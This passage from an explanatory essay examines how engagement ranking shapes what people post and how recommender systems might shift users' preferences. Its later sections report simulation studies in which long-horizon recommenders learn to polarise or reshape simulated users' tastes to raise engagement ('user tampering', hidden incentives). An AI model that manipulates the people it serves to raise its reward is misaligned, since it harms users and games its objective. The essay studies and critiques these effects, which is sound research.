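Immorlica and colleagues also find that making the ranking harder to game lowers the average quality of what people consume. Creators still need to game it to win, so they put more effort into that and less into quality. The researchers infer that publishing the ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, may raise quality by making the formula easier to game. This doesn't count against Facebook's demotions, which change what the ranking rewards and not just how hard it is to game. Higher quality also doesn't guarantee that users benefit, as the first row of the table shows.

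The model fits clickbait less well than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, but clickbait works because they can't. When they model ranking by clicks, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret the point of zero benefit as the point at which a user quits the platform, but real users put up with many disappointing videos before quitting.

### Influence without a change of preference

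Someone who clicks on a video that falsely reports a president's resignation may want the same thing she wanted before, which is to know whether the president has resigned. The title changed what she believed the video contained. She would have chosen differently if the titles had been accurate, but she would also have had different beliefs about what she was choosing between, so this isn't evidence that her preferences changed.

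Her click still affects what she sees later. In the two-video example, video A gets 100 of the 140 clicks, or 71%, but only 14% of the viewing time. A model trained on clicks would predict that people prefer videos like A, while one trained on viewing time would predict the opposite for the same people. If the platform uses clicks, it shows more videos like A, and the maker of B has a reason to write titles like A's. Even users who dislike exaggerated titles may then find few others to click on, and the log will make it look as if they have come to like them.

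Upworthy's archive suggests that readers may become less likely to click on its style of headline over time. Headlines published one standard deviation later in the period had about 27% lower odds of getting a click. Robertson and colleagues suspect that the style worked best while it was new. But the archive doesn't track individual readers, so the decline could also have come from a change in who was visiting the site.

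## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and its effect on what people post

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts that friends and relatives would discuss with each other. Within about a year, publishers and political parties told the company that the new ranking rewarded angry posts and that they felt pushed to write more of them. If they were right, ranking can change what everyone on a platform sees by changing what gets posted, even if no one's tastes change.

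### The change and the reasons for it

Facebook began the change on 11 January 2018 (Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, 2018). Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained that the software would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher up (*Bringing People Closer Together*, 2018). Posts from friends and family would take priority over public content, such as posts from publishers and businesses. Pages whose posts drew few comments would likely lose the most reach. Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting, as it did clickbait.

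Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that watching videos and other media passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the ranking change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

The company also had a less publicised reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

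Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

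A like earns 1 point and a significant comment earns 30, and an insulting comment can count as much as a kind one. Suppose an article about houseplants gets 1,000 likes and 10 significant comments. Before any multipliers, it earns 1,300 points. A post that starts a quarrel and gets 200 likes and 100 significant comments earns 3,200.

As Zuckerberg had predicted, people spent less time on Facebook. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

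### The angry reaction and the reshare bonus

Facebook changed the weight of emoji reactions several times. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report on the internal documents, give these values:

| Date | Weight in the ranking, where a like counts 1 |
|---|---|
| 2017 | All emoji reactions: 5 |
| 2018 | All emoji reactions: 4 |
| 2020 | All emoji reactions: 1.5 |
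| September 2020 | "Angry": 0; "love" and "sad": 2 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news. This is only a correlation. Stronger evidence came when the company cut the weight of "angry" to zero, after which users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these effects. The change to "angry" may not account for the whole improvement, because Facebook was also adjusting other weights at the time. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes.

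The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objected that "love" had far more influence than "angry" because people used it 25 to 30 times as often. In a typical week people clicked "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, the love reactions were worth 55 billion likes and the angry ones about 2.1 billion. But ranking depends on how posts compare with each other, so a post with 1,000 angry reactions gained as much as it would have from 5,000 likes, however rarely people used the button elsewhere. The objection does show that Facebook was favouring strong reactions in general rather than anger over affection, but some of the worst posts got a lot of strong reactions.

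Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this bonus for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made this change for those subjects in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to tests. By her account, he didn't want to launch the change if it came with "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

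Demotions couldn't always offset such bonuses. The average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even if a demotion halved its score.

These tests are good evidence that the weights affected which posts people saw. But they measured the effect on posts people were already writing, and the complaints from outside the company were about what people had started to write.

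### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Articles on self-care and animals got little attention. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

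Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46%, so outrage did not guarantee an outlet more traffic. The change reduced the space for all publishers and made them compete for comments in the remaining space, so an outlet could do badly overall even if its angriest posts did better than its others.

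The evidence of complaints from political parties comes mainly from a report that Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 after a trip to the European Union. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Tech Brew (2021) reported that Frances Haugen, the former employee who copied the documents, made these conversations a central part of her case against the company.

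The parties' explanation deserves some weight because few politicians enjoy admitting that they run a negative campaign, but blaming Facebook is also convenient for them. The published accounts don't name the Polish party, so outsiders can't check its estimate against its posts. The closest thing to a check is an analysis for The Washington Post, in an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). It found that negative posts by Polish parties became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seemed to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere.

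Other outside evidence is no stronger. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied the pages of local parties in the United States. In the first half of 2019, Republican posts got twice as many shares in total as Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more often. The shift came towards the end of 2018, many months after the announcement, and the researchers said it was difficult to know what had caused it, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The finding also concerns reach, which Republicans could have gained without changing what they posted. The tracking company NewsWhip found that many popular articles on Facebook in 2019 were about abortion, religion and guns, but as Nieman Lab noted, such articles might have risen without the ranking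 change.

Facebook replied that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, many of which it said had been growing for decades. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also cited research that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative. Zuckerberg called it illogical to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to angry posts. That argument is about the company's motives, and a formula that counts comments can reward anger even if nobody at the company wants it to. In denying that the change was the source of the world's divisions, Facebook was answering a much larger claim than its own researchers had made. They had said that the ranking had unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

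### The documents and testimony of 2026

In March 2026 the BBC published testimony from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and at TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. In one, staff wrote that the ranking offered creators a path that "maximises profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". In another study, Meta's researchers described the mistake of inferring preference from engagement. They noted that people engage more with posts that outrage them, and that "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it".

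The Washington Post's 2021 coverage of the European trip already included a line comparing such posts to fast food, so the two sets of documents overlap, and the later set shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation.

The newer material mostly concerns Instagram Reels, the short-video service that Meta launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Comments on Reels had a 75% higher prevalence of bullying and harassment than comments on the main Instagram feed, 19% more hate speech and 7% more violence and incitement. Ranking alone can't account for these gaps, because the two services also differ in their videos and audiences. Former staff said Meta gave Reels 700 extra people but refused safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people for election work. An engineer the BBC calls Tim said senior management stopped limiting "borderline" posts, which are harmful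 but legal, because Meta was losing to TikTok.

Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender system until 2024, said that its engineers treated each video as an ID number and relied on other teams to remove harmful ones. He noticed more borderline videos as the company tried, almost weekly, to improve the system. A current member of TikTok's safety staff showed the BBC cases in which a mocked politician's complaint had higher priority than teenagers' reports. These cases are evidence about moderation, but only weak evidence about what the ranking rewards.

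Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said that separate teams handle child-safety cases. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents it as fact that both companies deliberately weakened moderation. The BBC's evidence for that is mostly testimony, some of it anonymous.

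### How a ranking rule could change everyone's options

The argument about supply begins with the ranking giving one style of post more reach. People see which of their posts reach more readers and write more of that kind, or those who already write them gain followers while others give up. This changes the pool of posts that every feed draws from, including the feeds of people who never altered a setting.

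Suppose ten publishers each post ten times a day, and two of each publisher's posts are angry. A woman who follows all of them in a chronological feed sees 20% angry posts. A ranked feed that gives each angry post twice the exposure of a calm one would show 33%. Five of the publishers notice the extra exposure and raise their angry posts from two a day to five. The ranked feed now shows 52% angry posts, and the woman's chronological feed shows 35%. Her clicks on angry posts would rise by three quarters even if her tastes stayed the same.

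A researcher who compared the two feeds after the publishers had adapted would find a gap of 17 percentage points. The comparison would not show the rise from 20% to 35%, because that rise affects both feeds. For the same reason, experiments that change individual users' feeds, such as those on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, miss effects on what gets posted.

### Do people learn to post what travels?

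The most direct research on the second and third steps is by the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues. In 2017, they reported that tweets got about 20% more retweets for each word that was both moral and emotional. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* starts from this result. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn later found that the pattern didn't hold consistently in other sets of tweets, and that a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z could also predict retweets.

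In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users whose outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual expressed more outrage the next day. A doubling of this feedback was associated with a 2–3% rise in outrage. The researchers controlled for several other influences, but a shocking news story could still have raised both the likes on one day and the outrage on the next.

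Two experiments with 240 people in total addressed that problem. Participants used a simulated Twitter and chose between outraged and neutral posts, while the researchers controlled how many likes each kind received. When outrage earned more likes, people learned to choose it more often. They also followed the norms of the feed they were shown. On the real Twitter, users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to feedback. Once a style is normal, people may keep it up without much reward.

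These experiments show that feedback can teach people to express outrage, at least during a laboratory session. The Stack Overflow experiment described earlier shows that random upvotes can affect how much people post for weeks. In a 2012 experiment on 689,003 users, Facebook hid some emotional posts from their feeds for a week, and the tone of the users' own posts shifted in the same direction as their feeds. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what users wrote fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations. So a feed can influence what people write even without rewarding them for it, though this effect was tiny.

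In Brady's experiments and on Stack Overflow, the feedback was likes or votes, which people would also get in a chronological feed. The political scientist Kevin Munger has argued that audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and he is sceptical of the power that companies and critics attribute to algorithms. Ranking adds to the audience's influence by showing posts to more people when they get early reactions. Nobody has measured how much of the learning would remain without ranking.

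### Ranking as a selection environment

Clementson (2026) combines these ideas in a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He argues that researchers keep asking whether ranked feeds change readers' beliefs and overlook how repeated ranking changes the messages available to everyone. He describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages. Posters learn which ones spread, and the supply gradually shifts. This would explain how experiments can find mixed effects on readers' opinions over a few months while the information available to those readers gets worse.

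The argument correctly identifies a gap in experiments on individuals. But if those experiments can find no effect on readers even when the supply of posts is seriously harmed, such findings can never count against the theory. The theory therefore needs separate evidence about what people post.

Two studies looked for such evidence and didn't find the expected shift. Juliane Lischka and Marcel Garz followed 37 German news outlets over 54 months, a period that included Twitter's introduction of a ranked feed. Clickbait in the outlets' tweets was already growing while the feed was chronological, and neither the tests of ranking in 2015 nor the full launch in 2016 was associated with an increase.

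Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the American elections of 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and the Capitol riot got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the subjects that voters cared about most, and even those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This seems to be partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same subject, although divisive tweets still generally did better. The researchers also suspect that candidates stay close to voters' priorities to look authentic and electable.

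This counts against the strongest version of the selection argument, but it doesn't contradict the Polish party's account. Ramaswamy and Bailey measured which topics candidates discussed, while the party said it had changed its tone. A candidate can keep talking about health care and become nastier about it. Candidates also answer to voters, so they have more reason to hold back than an anonymous page funded by advertising.

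Facebook's internal tests therefore support the first step of the argument, and small-scale experiments support the learning steps. The evidence that Facebook's 2018 change made publishers and parties angrier is still limited to what they told the company and trends that could have other causes. A platform could test the claim directly by removing the comment bonus from the posts of randomly chosen Pages, for all their readers, and comparing what those Pages write over the following months with what other Pages write. Motyl told the BBC that he had run ranking experiments on as many as hundreds of millions of people, so Meta has the means to do this. Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Merrill and Oremus describe an internal test of this kind.

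## Simulated recommenders that learn to shift their users' preferences

The complaints about Facebook's 2018 change were about what people posted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that a recommender can also gain by changing what readers want. If he is right, training can directly reward that change. Most tests of this idea use simulated users, because researchers can look up their preferences at any moment and compare them with earlier ones.

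### Russell's argument

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell considers a system designed to maximise clicks. He writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to look for items the user already likes. A platform gets more clicks from predictable users because it can choose items for them with more confidence. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system would push users towards extremes even though nobody had told it anything about politics. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff quotes the passage in his 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* and calls the claim bold and surprising.

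Russell has since made the claim both tentatively and as fact, and the tentative version is closer to the evidence. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a United States Senate subcommittee, he wrote that theory and simulations "suggest" recommenders work this way, and that the companies' secrecy prevents the large experiments that could test it. But in his spoken statement, published as *AI Regulation* (2023), he said that social media algorithms had learned to maximise clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies".

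A platform gains from a user who is very likely to click on the best item it can find for her. Predictability alone doesn't help the platform, since someone who ignores every video is perfectly predictable. Extreme views might make a user more likely to click, but so might a strong interest in chess.

The argument also depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. Suppose a user clicks on ordinary items at a rate of 0.5 per step. She clicks on another item at a rate of only 0.4, but after seeing it, she clicks on whatever the system shows her next at a rate of 0.8.

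| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The other item first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A myopic recommender is trained to maximise only the response to the next item, so it rejects the other item, which has a click rate of 0.4 rather than 0.5. A long-horizon recommender maximises engagement summed over many future steps, so it picks the other item. Engineers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that bring more reward. They often make later rewards count for less, but here the recommender still does better by picking the other item as long as a click at the next step counts for more than a third of a click now. Even if the other item raised her later click rate only to 0.55, the two options would produce equal expected clicks over three steps, and the other item would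 produce more over any longer run.

The calculation is the same whatever makes her click more. The item may have given her a new taste, or it may have been the first episode of a series she would always have enjoyed. Freitas-Groff draws this distinction, arguing that introducing someone to a YouTube channel can make their later clicks easier to predict without changing what they want. The calculation therefore shows why a long-horizon system might recommend a worse item now, but not that it would gain by changing anyone's preferences.

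### Simulated users whose tastes can move

In his testimony, Russell cited a simulation from a paper he co-wrote, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulation represents each user's preference and each item as directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if the item matches the preference exactly, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

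At each step the user sees a feed and picks one item from it. The chance of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the feed) · exp(β x·u)

where u is the user's preference, x·u is the engagement from the item, and β sets how consistently the user acts on the preference. If β is 0, users choose at random. If it is high, they nearly always choose something close to their preference.

The simulated users then update their preferences. They expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that would make the expected feed more engaging, while giving weight to the preferences they already have. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. In this simulation, someone whose feed is mostly football tends to grow fonder of football, because they expect to see more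 of it and liking it would make the feed more engaging.

The researchers also made some tastes produce more engagement than others by varying β around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. If the feed is an even mix of everything, average engagement under the formula is about 0.45 per step for a user at 80 degrees and about 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees, because the second user chooses much more consistently. The simulated users start at around 130 degrees, near the lower peak, so a recommender that can move them to the higher one could increase engagement a lot.

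### Estimating a shift from logs

On a real platform, nobody can observe u directly. Carroll and colleagues wanted a method that a company could apply to its existing records before launching a new recommender, so they gave their software only the feeds that users saw and the items they picked, which a platform would have. They generated 10,000 ten-step histories under a mixture of older recommenders and used 7,500 for training.

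The learned model works in three steps:

1. It reads a user's feeds and choices so far and estimates the probability of each possible preference at the next step.
2. It combines that estimate with the next feed, using the choice formula above, to predict which item the user will pick.
3. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the records as likely as possible.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers generate a feed with it, draw a simulated choice from the model, add the feed and the choice to the history, and repeat. Averaging many of these runs gives the expected path of preferences under a recommender that no one has used yet.

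Because the records include each feed, the model can allow for changes in exposure like those in the earlier cooking example. But the method has to assume the choice formula, and nobody knows the right one for real people. If a user starts picking football more reliably, her taste may have changed, or she may be following the same taste more consistently, and her choices alone may fit either explanation. The estimates were still good when the researchers gave the model a moderately wrong formula, but got worse when the formula was further off.

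### Safe shifts and the penalty

Forecasting a shift in preferences doesn't settle whether the shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe" paths that preferences could take, which they more or less trust, and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. This lets them avoid defining bad shifts.

One safe path is for preferences to stay where they started. The researchers call this very crude, since people change their minds all the time. The other is the path preferences would take if a recommender showed items at random, which they call the natural preference shift. Ideally they would have used the path of someone who could see and take in everything available, but no one can do that, so the data doesn't exist.

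They measure departures by asking how engaging the chosen items would have been for the person the user would otherwise have been. If a man now enjoys his feed but would have found it dull a year ago, the feed scores well on his current preferences and badly on his initial ones. The penalised objective adds the scores together:

engagement under current preferences + ν₁ · engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ · engagement under random-feed preferences

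The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe paths count. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally. An ordinary recommender has both weights at zero, so completely replacing a user's preferences would not lower its score as long as the user stayed engaged.

### What the recommenders learned

The researchers trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty, and tested each on 1,000 runs. These are the average totals when the software had full access to the simulated users and the way their preferences changed:

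| Training | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over myopic training, from 5.71 to 7.49. Although nobody had programmed the recommender to move users, it achieved this by driving most of them to one region of the circle, far from where they started. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth −0.08, about the same as items unrelated to their tastes.

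The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less. Making a recommender myopic removes its incentive to shift preferences, but it still chooses what users see, and in this simulation what users see changes what they like.

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences, but its engagement fell to 5.28. That is 30% lower than without the penalty, and lower even than the plain myopic recommender's engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company would need some reason other than engagement to adopt the system. The items users chose also suited their original tastes better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), which may mean the recommender was catering to tastes they had begun to leave behind.

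The researchers then repeated the long-horizon training using only the learned model of users. The penalised system did nearly as well on the true simulated users as before, with a combined score of 15.52 instead of 16.05. The model was less accurate for detecting the problem in the original unpenalised system. It estimated that system's score by random-feed preferences at 2.05, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but a company relying on the estimate would have greatly underestimated the problem.

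### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that myopic training, the obvious remedy if long-horizon training creates the incentive to change users, can fail. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the system would still not learn that behaviour. Myopic training hides the incentive to change users without removing it, and a change elsewhere in the training can reveal it.

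They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like showing the 0.4-click item in the earlier example. A myopic program should defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

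The researchers then trained many myopic programs side by side and added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of programs from the best fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate had better scores at each comparison, so they spread. Large groups often ended up cooperating, although each program was still trained only on its immediate reward. In a further test without the outer loop, Q-learning, a standard training method, was set to ignore future rewards but kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its last move and its current move were usually the same, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that came from its earlier cooperation.

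Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases a reader's interest in similar ones. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate and shifted readers' interests faster and further. This held only for recommenders that were already right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate ones shifted readers' interests less with the outer loop than without it.

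Platform tests like those at TikTok and Netflix described earlier also form an outer loop. A version of a recommender that happened to make its users' tastes more profitable would do better in such a test, even if every model in it were myopic. Engineers compare far fewer versions than an automated search does, so the pressure toward such versions is probably weaker. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the programs between environments, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender. For a platform, rotation would mean moving users between versions during a test.

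### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe how a recommender can increase its reward by influencing users' opinions. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect how the user responds to the next recommendation, and that response is the system's reward. They call it user tampering when a system learns to increase its reward this way.

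Users' opinions don't appear in the system's data. In one example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical data on both of them, but probably only Alice will click on an article about national politics. Because the system never records opinions, an engineer can't simply forbid it to change them.

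In their simulation, a Q-learning program that recommended political posts consistently learned to polarise users early on and then show them posts that matched their new views. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on this work, reports that the simulated users became more extreme in their own views when exposed to opposing ones. This assumption comes from a 2018 experiment in which Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, but the change among Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment only partly supports the assumption.

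### Amplification without planning

A recommender may also strengthen preferences even if it gains nothing from doing so later. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, studied a standard design that learns a list of numbers for each user. It combines these with an item's numbers to get a score, which it uses to predict whether the user will like the item. After each response, it corrects the user's numbers to make the next prediction more accurate, without accounting for later steps.

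Users' preferences in this model drift, so that they like high-scoring items somewhat more than the system predicts and low-scoring items somewhat less. When the system raises its estimates for the items they liked, their real preferences stay ahead of the new estimates, and the cycle repeats. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the items, this process never settles. In their simulations, the chance of a user liking an item moved towards either 0 or 1, and the recommendations narrowed to items similar to the user's first interests.

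The proof needs only a little drift, but the simulations used a lot. At the middle setting, the formula turns a predicted 62% chance of a like into a true chance of 79%. The model also assumes that users always react more strongly than the system predicts, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's summary of the work, limits the finding to "certain user behaviors".

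The paper also reports an experiment on real Facebook users. More than a quarter of the videos each user saw in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook allows. The researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the feeds of a similar group unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

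So the ranking had been showing these people more of something than was good even for engagement. Kalimeris and colleagues take the result as a sign that echo chambers are a bad experience for users. But they didn't measure people's preferences before or after, and a system that overestimated a fixed taste would produce the same result.

### Simulations built to show a shift

All of these simulations include a rule by which recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed theirs so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings are like this. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news recommender happens "by construction". The values of 0.45 and 0.86 in the circle model show how strongly the built-in rule can favor preference shifts. The simulated users also have to pick something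 at every step, whereas real people can stop using a feed they find dull.

Simulations of this kind can still show that if recommendations change people's tastes, and some tastes yield more engagement than others, ordinary training can produce a recommender that exploits this without anyone intending it. That wasn't obvious in advance, and it answers the objection that a program that only counts clicks couldn't end up manipulating anyone. But the simulations don't show how far or how fast real tastes move, which is most of what people want to know. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

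Another problem with using a random recommender as the natural baseline is that users adapt to random feeds too. In the circle model, the random recommender pulled preferences towards 80 degrees, away from both where they started and where the other recommenders took them. There is no obvious reason to call that path natural. The tastes someone might form from seeing random posts on a real platform also seem a strange standard for a healthy life online. Carroll and colleagues reply that their list of safe paths is meant to be cautious and incomplete, and that it will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

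Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that any such baseline ignores what users think of the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, and one author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a cooking channel taught him to enjoy them, the penalty would count against the recommender that suggested the channel. Another man might start watching gambling videos and hate that he does. The two shifts could be equally large, and comparing them with a random feed wouldn't show which one was welcome.

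Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences, for example by showing people what the system has inferred about their tastes and letting them correct it, or by asking for consent before recommending something likely to change them. This seems the better standard, but it is harder to apply because the system would have to predict how an item will change someone before requesting consent. People also can't always judge in advance whether they will be glad of a new taste. And, as they admit, a recommender could aim to change the meta-preferences too.

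Removing the incentive to change users avoids some of this trouble. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people differs from one with an incentive to keep them the same. A system with no such incentive would leave users free to change their minds because of a good argument, while Carroll's penalty would work against that. But a system can still shift users by accident without any incentive to do so, as the myopic recommender in the circle model does.

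### The missing evidence from real users

Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system could do what Russell describes. He doubts that it is happening now, because changing people is hard. He expects any gain from making people more predictable to be too small to detect beside the much larger gain from showing them what they already like.

The point about noise applies less to a large platform. Suppose an item raises people's later click rate from 50% to 50.1%. Detecting that takes roughly two million observations with the item and two million without it, which a platform with a billion users can collect quickly. It is much harder to work out which of the hundreds of items someone saw last month caused the rise. A recommender is therefore more likely to learn a pattern that holds for millions of people, such as a type of video that makes new users come back, than a plan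 for changing one person's politics.

In a discussion of the post on another forum page, a commenter asked whether training would produce a recommender that showed fewer extreme political posts if those posts did nothing to make people more predictable. The commenter guessed not, because such posts get clicks straight away. If so, a myopic system would show them too, and the amount of extreme material in people's feeds is no evidence for Russell's mechanism.

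There is some evidence that recommendations affect real people. The rating experiments found that false predictions moved people's ratings by a fraction of a star, and in a 2023 experiment on X, people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. None of these experiments involved a system that had learned to shift preferences because doing so was rewarded.

Companies have trained recommenders over longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta up to 2022 and say that reinforcement learning had brought significant gains in real use. In a reply to Freitas-Groff on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter cites a 2018 paper in which Facebook described using deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The commenter notes that it is unclear from the paper whether a myopic method would have worked as well. In 2023, engineers at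 Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported that they had trained part of their recommender to shorten the time before users next opened the app. This target is fully long-horizon because the reward arrives only after the user has left.

Public information for 2025 and 2026 is patchy. Kuaishou's 2025 report on OneRec, a model that generates recommendations directly, describes reinforcement learning in a live system that handled about a quarter of the app's requests. But the reward came largely from another model's prediction of how the user would respond to the recommended videos. Reinforcement learning with such a reward can be nearly as myopic as a click predictor, so knowing that a system uses reinforcement learning tells us little about its incentive to shift users' preferences.

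The ranking formula that X published in August 2026 looks myopic too, since it has no term for how a post might change the user's later interests. But it rewards predicted follows, and a follow can affect the feed for months. X's engineers also chose the formula's weights, and if they did so by comparing engagement over several weeks, the formula may reflect longer-term effects even without a term for them. Meta's 2026 documents on Facebook don't describe how the company chose which actions to predict.

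A company could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning some users to a myopic recommender and others to a long-horizon one for several months, then giving both groups the same feed and comparing what they chose. The groups should soon choose alike if the long-horizon system had worked by finding better items, but keep choosing differently if it had worked by changing tastes. The company would still have to check that a lasting difference didn't arise merely because one group had learned about more channels. It could also ask users whether they were glad of the change. Any platform that already runs both kinds of system would need little new engineering to do this.

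### Language models trained on user feedback

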